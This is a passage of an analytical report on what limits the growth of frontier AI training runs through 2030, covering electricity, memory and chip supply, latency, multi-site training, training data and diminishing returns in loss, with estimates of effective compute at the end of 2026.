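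Such long runs now look less likely. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, expects run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. According to Epoch AI's summary, the study forecasts that the power demand of the largest runs will grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year and reach 4 to 16 GW in 2030. That much power would support 100-day runs 3.4 to 4.0 OOMs above GPT-4.

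The forecast describes demand, and Epoch AI cautioned that suppliers might not be able to meet it, especially at the upper end. The record for power at a single site has grown 2.3x a year, so the largest sites have so far kept up with the lower end of the forecast.

Total power for AI has grown faster than the 2024 study assumed. By July 2026, AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI. If chip sales grow 2.5x in 2026, the chips sold by the end of the year will need roughly 50 GW once they are all running. Estimates of the United States' share of the world's AI computing range from half to three-quarters, so the country could pass the study's 30 GW in 2027, three years early. Anthropic has estimated that the American AI industry will need at least 50 GW by 2028.

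### Whether electricity is the binding limit

Like the 2024 study, *The AI Power Surge*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks power as the main limit. It compared financing, chips and electricity and judged only electricity a serious threat to growth through 2030. In its fastest scenario, generative AI needs 84 GW by 2030, about the record peak demand on the main Texas grid.

But 84 GW is only 11% of US peak demand, and Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America already has the electricity. The difficulty is delivering it to data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2024, developers of new power projects above 20 MW waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect to the grid, then took another 35 months to start commercial operation. A new data centre typically waits one to three years for its own connection,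 and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, take more than two years on average to arrive.

These delays already limit some of the best-known projects. In late 2025, The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight buildings at OpenAI's Abilene site until new transmission lines were ready, although Oracle had mentioned up to twenty. The grid authority for the region that includes Pennsylvania and Northern Virginia had failed to approve any of twelve proposals for handling rising demand.

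Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually from natural gas. xAI's Colossus in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of gas turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power can get a data centre running a year or more sooner, but they regard it as a temporary source until the grid connection is ready. On-site power works well for hundreds of megawatts but becomes difficult for several gigawatts, because it is hard to make reliable at that scale and few contractors have tried.

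Turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold its output through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the wait for a large turbine at two or three years, while The Information puts it at five to seven. Data centre builders turned to smaller turbines, but those were also nearly sold out until 2028.

Some argue that companies can pay their way around the problem because power costs little compared with chips. According to the 2024 study, a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt without carbon capture and $2,500 with it. A gigawatt of servers needs about 1.3 GW of supply, so the plant would cost $1.2 billion to $3.3 billion, or 3% to 7% of the cost of a $44 billion data centre. Fuel and backup equipment add to this, and turbine prices may have risen. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a company should be willing to pay double the usual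 American electricity price to open one year sooner. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

The United States has built on this scale before, adding a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year. Data centre operators can also outbid most other customers for equipment. The Information cites an architect of on-site systems who expected 10 GW of private power projects to start in 2026, up from 4 GW in 2025.

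A rich developer can outbid others for turbines and transformers, but the industry as a whole has to wait for manufacturers to expand. Electricity therefore affects when a site opens more than how large training runs can eventually become. Delays still matter in a forecast for a specific date, because when compute is growing by 0.5 OOM a year, a one-year delay leaves a developer 0.5 OOM below where it would otherwise have been.

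### Wafers, packaging and memory

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* divides the production of an AI chip into three main inputs: logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Logic is the circuits that do the arithmetic, which the Taiwanese company TSMC prints on silicon discs called wafers. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the logic and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory on one base, and TSMC's main process for this is called CoWoS. A shortage of any of the three delays the finished chip.

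The 2024 study expected packaging and memory to be the tightest limits. TSMC could package about 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and expected to reach 33,000 to 35,000 a month by the end of 2024. It planned to grow by 60% a year through 2026, which implies almost 90,000 a month by the end of that year. Forecasts for memory growth were similar, at 45% to 60% a year. Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Together, these rates would make new computing capacity grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year.

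Actual growth of 2.5x a year since 2024 is in the upper half of that range. The study was also right about which inputs would be scarce. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. AI chip designers can get more logic wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, but there are almost no other buyers of HBM or CoWoS packaging to outbid.

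Memory has since become the clearest shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that AI chips used nearly all the HBM produced in the second half of 2025, and that all three major suppliers have effectively sold out. It forecasts that the bottleneck will last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers, and even for the machines inside them. They probably wouldn't do this if they could get more memory from existing factories by paying a higher price.

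By March 2026 the spare capacity for making logic chips was also shrinking. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described shortages of memory and of wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced.

These shortages have slowed some buyers but have not stopped overall growth. The total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled in the third quarter, partly because the chips were faster, but the number of chips also rose by 65%, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the institute's recent findings. One quarter does not establish a trend, and Google may have gained memory and wafers that other companies lost.

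How long this can continue depends on how many factories exist. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that adding equipment to an existing plant takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to receive the machines. Building an advanced factory from scratch takes four to five years, so one begun at the end of 2026 would produce little before 2031. Almost all the chips for a 2030 training run will come from factories that already exist or are under construction.

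The supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits and are made only by the Dutch company ASML, may eventually limit chip production. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, notes on an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, predicts that these machines will be the limit from 2028 to 2030. ASML makes about 70 a year and expects to reach 100 by 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of AI chips, the roughly 700 in existence by 2030 would support at most 200 GW. These secondhand figures are only a rough guide, but they leave ample room for one 16 GW training run.

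A single training run is also limited by its share of the world's chips. In the 2024 study, the most that one run was likely to get was 26%, allowing for competitors and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimated in 2025 that a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way. If runs stay the same length and their compute grows 4x a year while installed capacity grows 2.3x, that share reaches 26% in a little over four years, or in three years if their compute grows 5x a year. The largest run's compute could therefore have to slow to the growth rate of installed capacity between 2028 and late 2029, even if no factory misses its target. Installed capacity has recently grown faster than 2.3x a year, which would delay the slowdown by up to about a year if it continued.

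None of these estimates allows for a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. CSIS explicitly excluded that possibility when it concluded that chip supply was manageable.

### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Each update to a model's weights depends on the previous one, so chips can share only the work within a single update. A larger batch (the group of training examples used for one update) keeps more chips busy. It also improves each update, so the run needs fewer of them, but only up to a critical batch size, beyond which extra examples add little. A bigger run must then make more updates in sequence within the time available for training.

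Each update takes a minimum amount of time, because data must pass through the network's layers one after another and then back again. The 2024 study counted eight steps per layer. Each step took at least 13.7 microseconds in a server with eight chips: 4.5 for the calculation and 9.2 for the chips to exchange results. Every update therefore takes at least about 110 microseconds per layer, and adding more servers does not shorten this.

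Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, which people have speculated was GPT-4's largest batch size. It also assumed that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the parameter count, and that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the parameter count. On those assumptions, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and need 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Training it would take about 230 million updates, leaving a tenth of a second for each, which is enough time for roughly 800 layers.

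Chips in different servers take longer to exchange results than chips in the same server. Epoch AI estimated the delay at 50 microseconds per step for a cluster of 300 million H100s, which lowers the largest possible training run to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit would be higher if larger models can train on larger batches, but that is a conjecture. Allowing for this and other uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated that latency limits runs to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 1 × 10³² FLOP, at least 1.2 OOMs above its overall result.

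This margin depends heavily on the batch size. Under the study's assumptions, the time a run needs is proportional to N^(4/3)/B, where N is the number of parameters and B is the batch size. If the time is fixed, N can grow only as B^(3/4). Training compute is proportional to N², so its maximum grows as B^(3/2). If useful batches were 6 million tokens instead of 60 million, the limit of 7 × 10³⁰ would fall about 32-fold to 2.2 × 10²⁹, barely above the run the study considered feasible. The limit scales with run time in the same way, so shortening the run from nine months to 100 days would lower it to about 1.6 × 10³⁰.

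Chips would also become less productive before a run reached the wall, because they would spend more of each update waiting. Developers can push the wall back somewhat by putting more chips in each tightly connected group, adding direct links between servers, or using fewer layers. Meta modified Nvidia's communication software for Llama 3.1 and says this saved tens of microseconds per exchange in some cases.

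### Training at several sites

If no single site has enough power, a developer can split each training batch among several sites. Each site calculates its own corrections to the weights, and the sites combine these before the next update. For a model with 16 trillion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, one modern network switch would need about 5 seconds to send the corrections. Distance would add little to this, since even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre connecting sites across the United States, signals would take only 0.11 seconds to make the two trips around the loop needed to combine the corrections.

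A single switch between each pair of sites would cap a 300-day run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 3.2 OOMs above GPT-4. Epoch AI expected developers to install 8 to 32 switches per pair, and switches to become 1.4x to 1.6x faster each year. It therefore estimated bandwidth of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, enough for at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Laying more fibre costs little compared with a cluster worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so these links are less likely than power to limit a run.

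Developers already train models across more than one cluster. Google reportedly used several data centres for Gemini Ultra, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as later examples. These cases show that the method works at 2025 scale, but Epoch AI could not tell how far apart the Gemini Ultra sites were. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would also be 2.6 to 3.2 OOMs larger than GPT-4.5, based on estimates of GPT-4.5's compute from the chips used to train it.

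Reinforcement learning may be easier to split across sites than pretraining, because the model generates its attempted answers through inference, which suits scattered sites. A developer could generate the answers wherever it has power and update the model at its best-connected site. This would help only with the reinforcement learning part of the run.

### How longer projects slow growth

Growth in compute can slow even when no input is in short supply. Suppose investors increase compute tenfold, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to do it again. If three successive rounds take two, three and four years, growth falls from 0.5 OOM a year to 0.33 and then 0.25. Larger projects lengthen the rounds because they require more construction before investors see a return.

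Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times gives these rough estimates:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
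| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On this basis, the essay's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Extrapolating OpenAI's growth would give a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain, as the essay later gives the expected increase as eight months rather than a year and allows that it could be four. The argument also applies mainly to a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

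The first year of evidence has gone against a sharp slowdown. The essay projected that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2x a year in dollar terms, but OpenAI planned to triple its spending in 2026. The essay also placed Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, while the plans known in June 2026 put it in January 2028. Investors have also not waited for each round's results. For example, Anthropic's commitments cover several years of compute it has not yet used. Signing contracts early removes much of the delay but exposes the buyer to larger losses if demand is lower than expected.

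The argument is stronger for chip factories, because their owners have to commit so far in advance. It is also stronger once training runs reach their practical limit of about nine months. Longer runs have contributed 1.4x a year to growth in training compute. Without that contribution, growth would fall from 4.8x to 3.4x (0.54 OOM) a year, unless developers add chips faster than before.

### The order of the constraints in 2027, 2028 and 2030

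| Year | Tightest limit | Next | Least pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | High-bandwidth memory | Power and grid connections | Latency |
| 2028 | Power and grid connections | Memory and advanced logic | Latency |
| 2030 | Chip factories | Power | Latency |

The ranking is most certain for 2027, with memory as the tightest limit because suppliers have already sold what they can make. Power is a close second because a site without a power connection cannot use the chips it receives. Power will limit some developers more than memory, depending on who booked memory or turbines first.

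Power may become a tighter limit than memory in 2028. Memory makers that began expanding in 2026 should have more to sell by then, if their upgrades take about as long as those at logic factories. GE Vernova's turbines are sold out through 2028, and a large transformer ordered at the end of 2026 would on average arrive in 2029. This ranking is much less certain, because memory production could be late and developers may have reserved more power equipment than they have announced.

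The evidence suggests that chips will limit AI scaling more than power in 2030, the reverse of the 2024 study's ranking. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, so companies can decide as late as about 2028 and still have them by 2030, although grid connections and gas pipelines could cause delays. Chip factories take too long to build for a decision that late to help. The largest training runs will also be approaching the maximum share of the world's chips that one developer can reasonably devote to a single run.

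Links between sites will also matter by then. A 100-day run 4 OOMs above GPT-4 would need 16 GW with 16-bit numbers, and according to the 2024 study, no local site was likely to exceed 10 GW. The developer would have to train at several sites unless it used 8-bit numbers throughout or trained for much longer. Latency would become a serious problem at that scale only if useful batches were far smaller than the study assumed.

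## Limits from training data, and the returns to larger runs

A larger training run also needs more data. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the limits set by data, power, chips and latency, and its estimate for data was the least precise. It estimated that the data available in 2030 would support a largest run of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP, a spread of 3.5 OOMs. The low end is below the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI judged feasible overall. Even with enough data, each extra OOM of compute lowers a model's loss by less than the one before, so developers also have to consider what the lower loss is worth.

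### How much data a run needs

A developer can spend extra compute on a bigger model or on more tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with the formula that Ho and colleagues later extended to measure algorithmic progress:

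L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. Since training compute is C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget has to give up tokens to get parameters. The loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more tokens, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

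The fitted values of α and β are close to each other, so the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens both grow roughly as the square root of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore stays nearly constant as compute grows. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

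This overturned the advice of the 2020 scaling law, which was to use ten times more compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more tokens. Developers had followed that advice and trained ever larger models, such as DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

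Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, but the published values for its scaling formula implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper, refitted the formula and got a ratio of about 20. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

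At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C FLOP needs D = √(20C/6) tokens. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 3 OOMs above GPT-4, would need about 260 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion. The uncorrected values would have given 700 trillion and 2,400 trillion.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, each with around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and assumed about 4 bytes per token. Their median estimate for the whole indexed web is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged that 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, and that repeating it in training is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Taking 20% of 510 trillion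 and multiplying by four gives roughly 400 trillion tokens, their estimate of the effective stock, of which only about 100 trillion are unique.

An effective 400 trillion tokens would support a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 3.4 OOMs above GPT-4. Villalobos and colleagues expected training sets to reach that size in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. But developers often train smaller models with more tokens per parameter than is ideal, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At five times the ideal ratio, the text would run out a year earlier, at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

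Training sets have since grown at about the expected rate of 2.4x a year. The largest disclosed sets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens in early 2024, and two released in 2025 had 36 and 40 trillion. Growth of 2.4x a year from 40 trillion would reach 400 trillion around the end of 2027.

A developer who runs short of text can still use more compute by training a larger model. According to the corrected formula, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP that makes a single pass over 100 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as an ideally balanced run of 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the shortage reduces effective compute by only 0.1 OOM. But the model would have 33 trillion parameters and be very expensive to run. At 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same approach would give just 0.3 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues had to drop five runs with ratios below 0.4 from their fit because the losses were far higher than the formula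 could fit. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore needs repeated text or another kind of data.

### What repeating the text buys

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out what a second or tenth pass over the same text is worth. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They summarised their results as an effective amount of data:

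D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is about 15. Four passes in total are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

Under this formula, more training never raises loss, although Muennighoff and colleagues did see loss rise in some of their own runs. A model that sees the same text too often begins to overfit, meaning that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with model size as well as with repetition. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best configuration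 is 950 million parameters and seven passes under Muennighoff's formula, but 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under the new one. Lovelace and colleagues tested both, and the larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how many passes over the data it takes before repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as new ones. The answer was about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter, and it hardly depended on model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is 5.5 passes. With a fixed amount of text, further compute also stopped lowering the loss at roughly that point. If this held at the frontier, 100 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 3.7 OOMs above GPT-4. But this is a very long extrapolation, because the models tested had at most 361 million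 parameters.

Better training methods can reduce the harm. Weight decay keeps a model's weights small, which discourages memorising. Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 and cut the penalty by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how good a model could get from only 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. They combined much stronger weight decay with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the usual approach would need 5.2 times as much text to match the result, even with unlimited compute. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but they trained a single model to imitate an ensemble eight times its size and kept 83% of the benefit.

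With a fivefold saving in text, a developer with 100 trillion good tokens could train as if it had 500 trillion. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving persists with more data, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale.

### Why sparse models run out sooner

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post, that 20 tokens per parameter badly understates what frontier models need, because most of them are sparse mixture-of-experts models. He cited measurements that a model using one in eight of its experts does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one using one in 32 does best with about six times as many. He also noted that Meta had found 40 tokens per parameter to be best for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Multiplying 40 by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one in 32 of its experts.

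| Tokens per active parameter | Basis | Tokens for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Tokens for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 260 trillion | 820 trillion |
| 40 | Llama 3.1 405B | 370 trillion | 1,150 trillion |
| 120 | One expert in eight | 630 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| 240 | One expert in 32 | 890 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

With 100 trillion unique tokens, the sparsest design would need nine passes over the data for the smaller run and 28 for the larger. Nesov thought that 14 passes would probably not work well, and that developers would use the compute for other things, such as training on video.

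Other work supports the direction of his argument. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that, at a given compute budget, sparser models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) builds on earlier findings that the advantage of a mixture of experts grows with the number of tokens. Repeating data may also help these models less. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which compared designs with up to 8.5 billion total parameters, reports that sparse models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do.

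The figure of 240 is much less certain, because it is the product of a ratio from one dense model and a factor from separate experiments on sparse models. A developer short of text can also choose a less sparse design and give up some of the efficiency.

One reader thought Nesov was too optimistic about repetition. A collection of tens of trillions of tokens already contains the same ideas many times in different words, so a second pass might add less than it does in a small experiment. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already include this effect, and that new text keeps lowering the loss however unoriginal it is. Another reader suggested this is because a model may have a weak grasp of anything that comes up only once in a hundred billion tokens, and even repetitive new text contains a few more examples of such things. Nesov also pointed to a result from Muennighoff and colleagues,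 in which two passes over the better half of a collection beat one pass over all of it, so repeating good text can be better than adding poor text.

### Other sources of data

Models can write training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues called synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the data limit, but described the evidence as mixed. Models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can lose the variety of human writing, though mixing in human text helps. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats paraphrases much like repeated passes over the same text, and estimates how many new tokens each paraphrased token is worth.

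Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, and thought this too little to prevent a shortage. Epoch AI was more optimistic in a later study, suggesting that images, video and audio could triple the supply. Neither study could determine how much an hour of video improves a model's ability to write or reason.

Private messages and closed social media platforms hold perhaps another two quadrillion tokens, which would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. Using this data would be a serious breach of privacy, and no single company has access to all of it. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

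Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems. If half the compute in a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP went to reinforcement learning, pretraining would require 580 trillion tokens instead of 820 trillion. But the developer would need a very large supply of problems whose answers a computer can check.

For dense models, then, text should not seriously limit runs up to about 3 OOMs above GPT-4. A run 4 OOMs above it would depend on heavy repetition, synthetic text or video working better at scale than anyone has publicly shown. For very sparse models, text could start to limit runs about an OOM earlier.

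### How much one more order of magnitude lowers the loss

When a developer balances parameters and tokens optimally, the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the corrected values of α and β, the exponent is −0.178, so each additional OOM of compute removes 34% of the remaining loss above the floor. The table applies this formula to runs of GPT-4's size and larger, assuming a dense model and enough new text for each run.

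| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.084 | 1.901 | – |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 0.055 | 1.873 | 1.5% |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 0.037 | 1.854 | 1.0% |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 0.024 | 1.842 | 0.7% |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 0.016 | 1.833 | 0.4% |

These falls are much smaller than the 11% per OOM from simple scaling laws, which have no floor. The simple laws describe small runs well because the floor matters little there. At 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the formula with a floor gives a similar fall of about 12% per OOM.

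The table is a rough guide at best. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of less than 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the last row lies more than 6 OOMs beyond their data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the predicted run gets further from the fitted runs. The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, slightly more than the gain from the first extra OOM.

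Repeating text could cancel much of the gain from a larger run. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the harm from repetition depended on the number of passes and on how much unique text the model had per parameter. If the same rule applies to a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 100 trillion unique tokens, repetition raises the loss by about 0.010, while the last tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 0.012. Stronger weight decay would reduce the harm, and the rule may not hold for such large models. But an increase in loss too small to notice in a small experiment could matter at the frontier, where the gains from more compute are also small.

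### What a small fall in loss can do

Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla gives a sense of how much such small falls in loss matter. The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%, close to the effect of the first extra OOM after GPT-4. (The measured difference on ordinary web text was larger, about 3.5%.) Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while Gopher scored 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

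The gains were also uneven. Chinchilla scored 18 points higher than Gopher on conceptual physics, no higher on machine learning and 5 points lower on college mathematics.

Loss is an average over all tokens, so the scaling law that predicts it doesn't predict which skills will improve. A fall of 0.028, the first step in the table, could mean that the model gives each correct token slightly more probability, such as 51.4% instead of 50%, which few users would notice. The same fall could come entirely from one token in a hundred, if the probability the model gave the correct token rose from 5% to 84% in those cases. If those tokens were the crucial steps in calculations, the model would go from nearly always getting them wrong to usually getting them right.

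### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, whose estimates for reinforcement learning were similarly pessimistic, argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling up pretraining has produced impressive models, but that the scaling laws used to justify it describe very poor returns. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. This relationship is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which looks like steady progress because it is hard to see how fast the required compute is rising.

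The size of the paradox depends partly on which loss one halves. Halving only the part above the floor takes about 50 times as much compute (1.7 OOMs), which is still a large increase but far less than a million times.

A common answer is that we should judge returns by what models can do, such as the length of the tasks they can finish, rather than by their loss. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that fails at 1% of steps has about an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If its failure rate halves, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 138 steps. Small improvements in reliability can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

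This answer helps less than it seems to. If each tenfold increase in compute cut the failure rate by 34%, as it does the loss above the floor, it would let models complete tasks only 1.5 times as long. Failure rates need not follow the loss, and a model that catches its own mistakes can do much better, but the longer tasks would then come from something besides lower loss.

The economic value of larger runs is a better reply to Ord, at least for a while. Suppose a final training run costs $1 billion and one ten times larger costs $10 billion. The extra $9 billion is 11% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's October 2026 rate, so even a modest improvement could pay for it. The next OOM would cost another $90 billion, more than a whole year's revenue at that rate. A growing business can afford poor returns while its training costs are small relative to its revenue, but Ord's argument matters more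 with each further OOM.

### GPT-4.5 and the gains since

GPT-4.5 was the clearest public test of larger pretraining after GPT-4, because OpenAI released it without the new reasoning training. Its reception in early 2025 was mixed. It had broader knowledge than its predecessors, and many users liked its writing, but it was expensive and did much worse than OpenAI's smaller reasoning models in competition mathematics. Its test scores were also low for the estimated size of its training run.

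That was disappointing, but it was not evidence that the scaling law had failed. The law predicts that ten times more compute will reduce loss by about 1.5%, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's loss. GPT-4.5 also looked weak beside rivals that had gained from a new, cheaper kind of training that it lacked.

A rough estimate can be made of how much of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 came from physical compute. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from test scores, GPT-5 stood 1.05 points above GPT-4, and ten times more compute raised scores by about 0.39 points. The gap is therefore equivalent to 2.7 OOMs of training compute with unchanged methods. If GPT-5 used three times GPT-4's compute, physical compute explains 0.5 OOM, or less than a fifth of the gain. Most leading models of the period used less than that, though Grok 3 and probably GPT-4.5 used far more. Even if GPT-5 used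 as much as the highest estimate for GPT-4.5, compute explains only about half of the gain.

The other components can account for the gap. Pretraining efficiency growing 3x a year adds about 1.2 OOMs over the 29 months between the two releases, and reasoning training with longer answers adds roughly 1 more. With 0.5 from physical compute, the total is 2.7. The match is this close partly by luck, because each component could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

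This division may also give pretraining too little credit, since post-training works better on a stronger pretrained model. Nesov made a version of this argument, citing experiments in which a model with reasoning training outperformed the original model when both had only a few attempts at each problem, but did worse when both had many. The crossover came between 8 and 400 attempts. On this evidence, reasoning training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, so pretraining sets the limit on what it can do. However, those experiments used short training runs and methods from early 2025. As Epoch AI noted, reinforcement learning has since enabled models to do new tasks, so the strong form of the argument no longer looks right.

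The gains continued in 2026, when better coding agents drove most of the surge in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Nobody outside the companies can yet say how much of the improvement came from larger pretraining runs. The leading developers had several times more computing capacity than in 2025 and could have trained much larger models, but they were also improving their post-training. We have no estimate of training compute for any leading closed model of 2026, so we cannot repeat the GPT-5 calculation for these models.

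## Adding the components: totals for 2026 and forecasts to 2030

Published estimates of the largest training runs stop at Grok 4, so a total for the end of 2026 has to be inferred partly from data centre sizes and the usual growth rates.

### The total at the end of 2026

The table covers the largest training run behind any model released by December 2026. It measures physical compute against the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4, and includes 3.75 years of algorithmic progress from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

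| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the largest run | Nobody has gone beyond Grok 4 | The largest site of May 2026 ran for 100 days | Growth of 5x a year since Grok 4 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Physical compute (OOMs) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | 2x | 3x | 6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency (OOMs) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
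| Effective compute (OOMs) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| As a multiple of GPT-4 | 300x | 8,000x | 200,000x |

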